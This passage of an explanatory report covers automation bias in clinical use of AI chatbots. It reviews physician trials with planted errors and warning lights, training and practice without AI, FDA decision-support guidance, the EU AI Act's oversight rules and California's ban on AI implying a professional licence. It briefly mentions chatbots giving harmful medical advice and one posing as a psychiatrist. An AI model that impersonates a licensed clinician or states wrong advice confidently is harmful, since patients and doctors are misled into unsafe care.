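Counting reports would not show how many people were injured. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, has five reports on the bromide case. Other cases never reach any database because the doctor never learns that a chatbot was involved. The man with bromide poisoning mentioned ChatGPT only after he had begun to recover, and some patients may never find out that a chatbot's advice was wrong.

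Journals and lawyers also favor dramatic cases. Neither has much interest in a chatbot that delays someone's care for a chest infection by two days, or in one that correctly tells a parent that a cold needs no antibiotics. The striking successes, such as the diagnosis after almost 30 years, are as unrepresentative as the disasters.

The number of users makes a handful of cases even harder to interpret. If ChatGPT's advice seriously harmed one in a million of the roughly 300 million people who ask it about health each week, that would be about 300 people a week, or nearly 16,000 a year. The published cases and lawsuits are far fewer, but cases go unrecorded for so many reasons that the true number could still be that high.

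## Tests of remedies, and what the rules require

To prevent wrong decisions, researchers have mostly tried to change what doctors see or do before they accept a model's advice. The most direct evidence is about warnings and comes from a randomized trial with doctors and a recent language model.

### Warnings beside the advice

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues, the Lahore team that planted errors in GPT-4o's advice. Seventy-two physicians worked on six vignettes and could open a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each. The researchers had put a clinically significant error into three of the six recommendations. All the physicians had at least ten hours of training in using a language model, including how to evaluate its answers.

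One group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two warnings, which the trial's registration describes. The first, at the top, was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets. The second, below it and next to the recommendation, was a score and a coloured light for that case. The score was the average of ratings from three language models from different families. The light was red if the score fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it reached that level but not 100%, and green at 100%.

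Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the team's earlier trial, flawed advice had lowered scores by 14 points, so the warnings may have recovered about half of such a loss. This comparison is rough because the two trials used different models and doctors.

The researchers tested both warnings together, and the coloured light probably accounted for most of the effect. ChatGPT's advice was wrong in half the cases, far more often than on standard tests, so the accuracy figure alone could have made physicians trust it more. Ventura and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which the accuracy people observed often influenced them more than the accuracy they were told about.

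The light also gave physicians new information, in effect a second opinion from three other models. The trial therefore does not show that warnings made anyone read more critically. Some physicians may have just followed the light, which would improve their scores as long as it was right.

The errors in the test were also probably easier for the lights to catch than errors in a clinic would be. The researchers chose the errors, so the three rating models had no particular reason to make the same ones. The models are more likely to share ChatGPT's errors, because language models learn from much of the same text and have difficulty with many of the same cases. Suppose each rating model gives full marks to 20% of wrong answers. If the three err independently, fewer than 1% of wrong answers get a green light. If they always make the same mistakes, 20% do, and a doctor may then trust those answers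 more than they would without a light. According to the registration, green lights still came with a caution, but nobody knows how much attention doctors pay to it.

Warnings can also make doctors reject good advice. The trial's 7.6-point gain is an average over flawed and sound recommendations, so doctors could have done worse on the sound ones. The table gives three invented combinations of results on flawed and sound recommendations that would each produce a gain of about that size, and shows what each would mean if errors were rarer.

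| Effect on flawed cases | Effect on sound cases | Average if half the cases are flawed | Average if one in 20 is flawed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +15 points | None | +7.5 | +0.75 |
| +20 points | −5 points | +7.5 | −3.75 |
| +10 points | +5 points | +7.5 | +5.25 |

When a model is usually right, the value of the warning lights depends almost entirely on how they affect doctors' response to correct advice. Red and orange lights on correct answers would do harm, but green lights on them could do a lot of good, since under-reliance was the larger problem among the kidney specialists who used GPT-5 and probably among the clinicians at Penda. A hospital that wants to use such lights should therefore test them on cases with a realistic error rate and record how long doctors spend on answers of each colour.

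### Answering first and looking twice

Doctors who write down a diagnosis before they open the chatbot can compare its answer with their own. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, summarises earlier research in which committing to a judgement first reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. That research covered single decisions, not long conversations.

The results with doctors are less encouraging. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, overall scores were about the same whether doctors answered before or after seeing the AI's answer. Chanda's dermatologists abandoned right answers even though they had all answered first. Committing to an answer may also make people reluctant to give it up. The kidney specialists answered first and kept about half of their wrong answers when GPT-5 was right. That trial had no group that saw GPT-5's answer first, so it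 cannot show how many of those mistakes came from committing first.

Answering first also takes time. In the 2024 diagnosis trial, doctors without GPT-4 spent more than nine minutes on each written case. A doctor who wants to know what a rash might be could lose most of the time the chatbot was supposed to save. The doctor does get some practice, though. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, points to the "generation effect", the finding that people remember information better if they produce it than if they read it. This suggests a doctor who drafts a list of diagnoses will remember more of the case than one who reads the model's list, although the effect was found in research on memory in general.

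Other designs let people see the advice but make them stop before accepting it. Doctors and pilots used routines like this long before chatbots, including checklists, a "diagnostic time-out", and a rule that a doctor must name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, describes earlier research in which people who had to consider why an AI's suggestion might be wrong over-relied on it less than people who got ordinary explanations. But users often found the most effective designs frustrating, complex or cumbersome, and people in hospitals tend to find ways around software like that.

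Forced second looks do not always work, either. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients were at risk of violence. Three designs of this kind failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among participants who do not much enjoy effortful thinking and who probably need the help most. People can pause or type a sentence when prompted without thinking about the patient. The red alerts at Penda had the same weakness until the company added coaching and feedback.

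If designers force a second look, they should probably limit it to a minority of cases. Stopping a doctor at every recommendation takes time in every case, and when the model is nearly always right, most of the resulting doubts will be about good advice. The lights in the Lahore trial are one way to choose the cases. Another is to choose those where the model disagrees with a doctor who answered first, but this misses the cases in which both made the same mistake.

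### Stating uncertainty and limits

A model can also state how sure it is. The evidence that this helps comes mostly from lay people. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, matching the wording of answers to the model's internal confidence helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models are now old and the questions were not about patients.

Ventura and colleagues ran a test closer to medicine in October 2025, with the 418 lay people in the UK who judged a skin-lesion classifier. Each prediction came with a melanoma score, a heat map and a reliability score, which was low if the image was unlike the classifier's training images. The two scores could conflict. One image had a melanoma score of 98 out of 100 but a reliability score of only 11, so the prediction looked almost certain even though the classifier had been trained on few similar images.

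The researchers varied only the introduction. Some participants saw no examples, and others saw reliable predictions, unreliable ones or both. A fifth group saw both kinds and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the classifier's answer. Only this last introduction reliably affected how closely people's ratings of individual predictions matched the classifier's performance, but the set of cases people happened to see mattered much more.

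This modestly supports telling users about specific weaknesses. Participants rated their trust but did not have to decide what to do about a mole, so the study cannot show how much correct advice they would have rejected. It also cannot show whether the reliability score helped, because everyone saw it. A concrete example of failure may still be more useful than the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes", which applies equally to every answer and so doesn't help users choose which to check.

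Researchers have mostly not tested stated uncertainty with doctors, except as part of the Lahore lights. Its value depends on whether the model's confidence is lower when it is wrong. If a model has the same confidence in a wrong dose as in a right one, stating that confidence accurately will not help a doctor tell them apart.

### Training in AI use

Training is the easiest remedy for a hospital to adopt, but little evidence shows that it prevents over-reliance. Both Lahore trials of planted errors recruited only doctors who had already been trained, so neither could measure the effect of training. To do that, researchers would have to train a randomly chosen half of the doctors and then give everyone the same mix of sound and flawed advice.

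The 20-hour course in the first Lahore trial took each doctor about half a working week, and a course may need to change whenever the model changes. A course that mainly teaches doctors to distrust the model could also do harm if the model is usually right, as in the earlier worked example.

Practice with feedback might do more than lectures. Ventura's participants did not become better judges of the classifier over 15 cases, but they were not told which predictions were right, so they had little to learn from. Doctors could work through old cases with a model's advice, accept or reject it, and then see what the patient had. This remains a proposal, and it would have to use the model the doctors use at work, since different models make different mistakes.

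### Practice without AI

Airline pilots sometimes fly by hand so that they can still do it when the autopilot fails. In 1983, Bainbridge suggested that factory operators likewise control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Scheduled practice without AI is still a proposal in medicine, and no trial covered here has tested it.

The worked example gives a rough idea of how practising without the model affects accuracy. A doctor who is right 70% of the time alone and 80% of the time with a model would lose about one percentage point of overall accuracy by working without it on one case in ten. If a doctor who never practised would slip to 60% unaided, accuracy with the model would fall to 76%, so practising would leave overall accuracy about three points higher than not practising. If the skill would not have faded anyway, patients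 would get slightly less accurate care with no benefit.

In the Polish colonoscopy study, the doctors had the AI only on some days. If they really lost skill, regular days without it did not prevent the loss. Practice may also need feedback, such as a second doctor who checks for what the first one missed.

Doctors can get some of the benefit while still using the model for every patient. They can diagnose the patient unaided and then consult the model before acting, which takes longer but doesn't reduce accuracy unless the doctor clings to the first answer. They can also practice on simulated patients and old cases, which carries no risk and is the closest equivalent of a pilot's simulator.

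Without waiting for trials, hospitals are adding safeguards meant to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement, which Diaz (2026) describes in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*. Banner Health, a US hospital system, reviews every AI tool before it reaches trainees, according to Dyrda (2026), in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*. Such a review can keep out bad tools, but residents can also stop thinking for themselves because a tool works well. Hospitals have to decide which skills to preserve before they can schedule any practice. Eric Poon of Duke Health said at the event Tanner covered that part of the job is working out "what are the skills that we need to retain?"

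### The US rule on independent review

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. In 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support software from the device rules (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). FDA revised its guidance on the exemption on 6 January 2026 and reissued it later that month. The guidance is not binding, but it shows developers which software FDA intends to regulate.

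Software has to meet four conditions to be exempt. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must work from medical information such as symptoms, test results and guidelines. It must support a health professional's judgement without replacing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

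FDA connects the fourth condition to automation bias. It warns that users may follow incorrect advice, or fail to act because the software gave no prompt. It also says that the bias increases in urgent situations, when there is too little time to consider other information. Software for urgent decisions therefore fails the fourth condition, and an alarm for sepsis or stroke remains a device. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), explains that the urgency test used to belong to the third condition.

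The revision also loosened the rule on software that gives one specific answer instead of a list of options. Such software still fails the third condition, but FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate. For example, a program may offer a single diagnosis based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values when the alternatives are "highly improbable", as long as a clinician reviews and finalises it. Lists do not clearly reduce over-reliance. Spitzer's radiologists followed a wrong first diagnosis much more often when it headed a list than when it came as a short answer. The greater risk is that a model presents a diagnosis as the only plausible one when it has missed another.

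The exemption depends heavily on a human check. FDA recommends that developers describe the software's purpose, method, data and validation results, and that the output flag missing or unexpected patient information. All of this could help clinicians, but a language model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer, and readers can mistake a relevant source for one that supports the answer, as the dermatologists in Chanda's study seem to have done.

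The fourth condition also concerns what the software is intended to enable, and a developer can meet it without showing that clinicians catch mistakes. FDA says only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases". A stricter version could require a trial with planted errors, in which clinicians using the software must do at least as well as clinicians without it.

The exemption covers only software for health professionals. FDA considers software that gives patients recommendations to be a device, but it intends to follow its existing policies, including a lenient one for low-risk wellness products. The legal definition of a device depends on the product's intended use, so companies have a reason to insist that a general chatbot is not meant for diagnosis, even if people use it for that.

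### Human oversight in the EU

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many AI medical devices and software for sorting emergency patients by urgency. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The article also explicitly requires that the design help them stay aware of automation bias.

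None of this applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Emergency triage systems must now comply from 2 December 2027. AI in medical devices has until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*.

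Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, and companies can keep selling new copies of the same type and model. A private hospital could therefore buy a system in 2029 that never had to meet Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Developers usually replace language models quickly, so many products may soon lose the exemption, but the exemption also gives companies a reason to keep an outdated model.

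Article 14 relies on a human check even more explicitly than the US exemption does. Some of its requirements, such as the ability to override the system, are necessary for any remedy, because clinicians cannot otherwise correct it. Awareness of automation bias, which it also calls for, is a much weaker protection. Neither training in the first Lahore trial nor long experience in the mammogram experiment that Sánchez reviews seems to have been enough to protect doctors from wrong advice. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a company could comply with a design that nobody has shown to work.

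The EU has also weakened a duty to train staff. The AI Act originally required organisations that provide or use AI to ensure their staff understood it well enough. Under the Omnibus, they only have to take measures to support that understanding. There is little evidence that training helps, so the change may matter less to patients than it seems. Ireland's first national guidance on AI in health and social care warns that over-reliance could deskill staff, according to The Irish Times' *Overreliance on AI risks ‘deskilling’ health sector staff, report warns* (2026).

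### California's ban on implied licences

California's governor approved the Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) in October 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. The state already banned people without a licence from using titles and phrases that imply they have one. The law extends those bans to companies that develop or deploy AI, and covers a system's advertising and what it does in use. It also bans any wording that implies a licensed human is giving the advice. Each use of banned wording counts as a separate violation, and the boards that license health professionals can ask a court to stop violations.

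This rule's main strength is that it does not depend on users noticing anything. A character such as Emilie, the supposed psychiatrist in Pennsylvania's suit, would be an obvious target in California. A system named "Dr. CaBot" is a less obvious target because its makers openly present it as an AI.

But the law covers only false credentials, so a chatbot that calls itself an AI can still recommend ten times the right dose while sounding like a specialist. Removing the credential may not change much, since telling people that a doctor had written GPT-3's answers made little overall difference in the experiment by Shekar and colleagues. A chatbot that poses as a clinician throughout a long conversation could be more persuasive than a label in a survey, so the ban may matter most for companion chatbots and people in distress.

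An older Californian law does rely on a human check. Clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about their health must disclose this and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. If the provider misses an error, the patient receives the error without notice that a model wrote the message.
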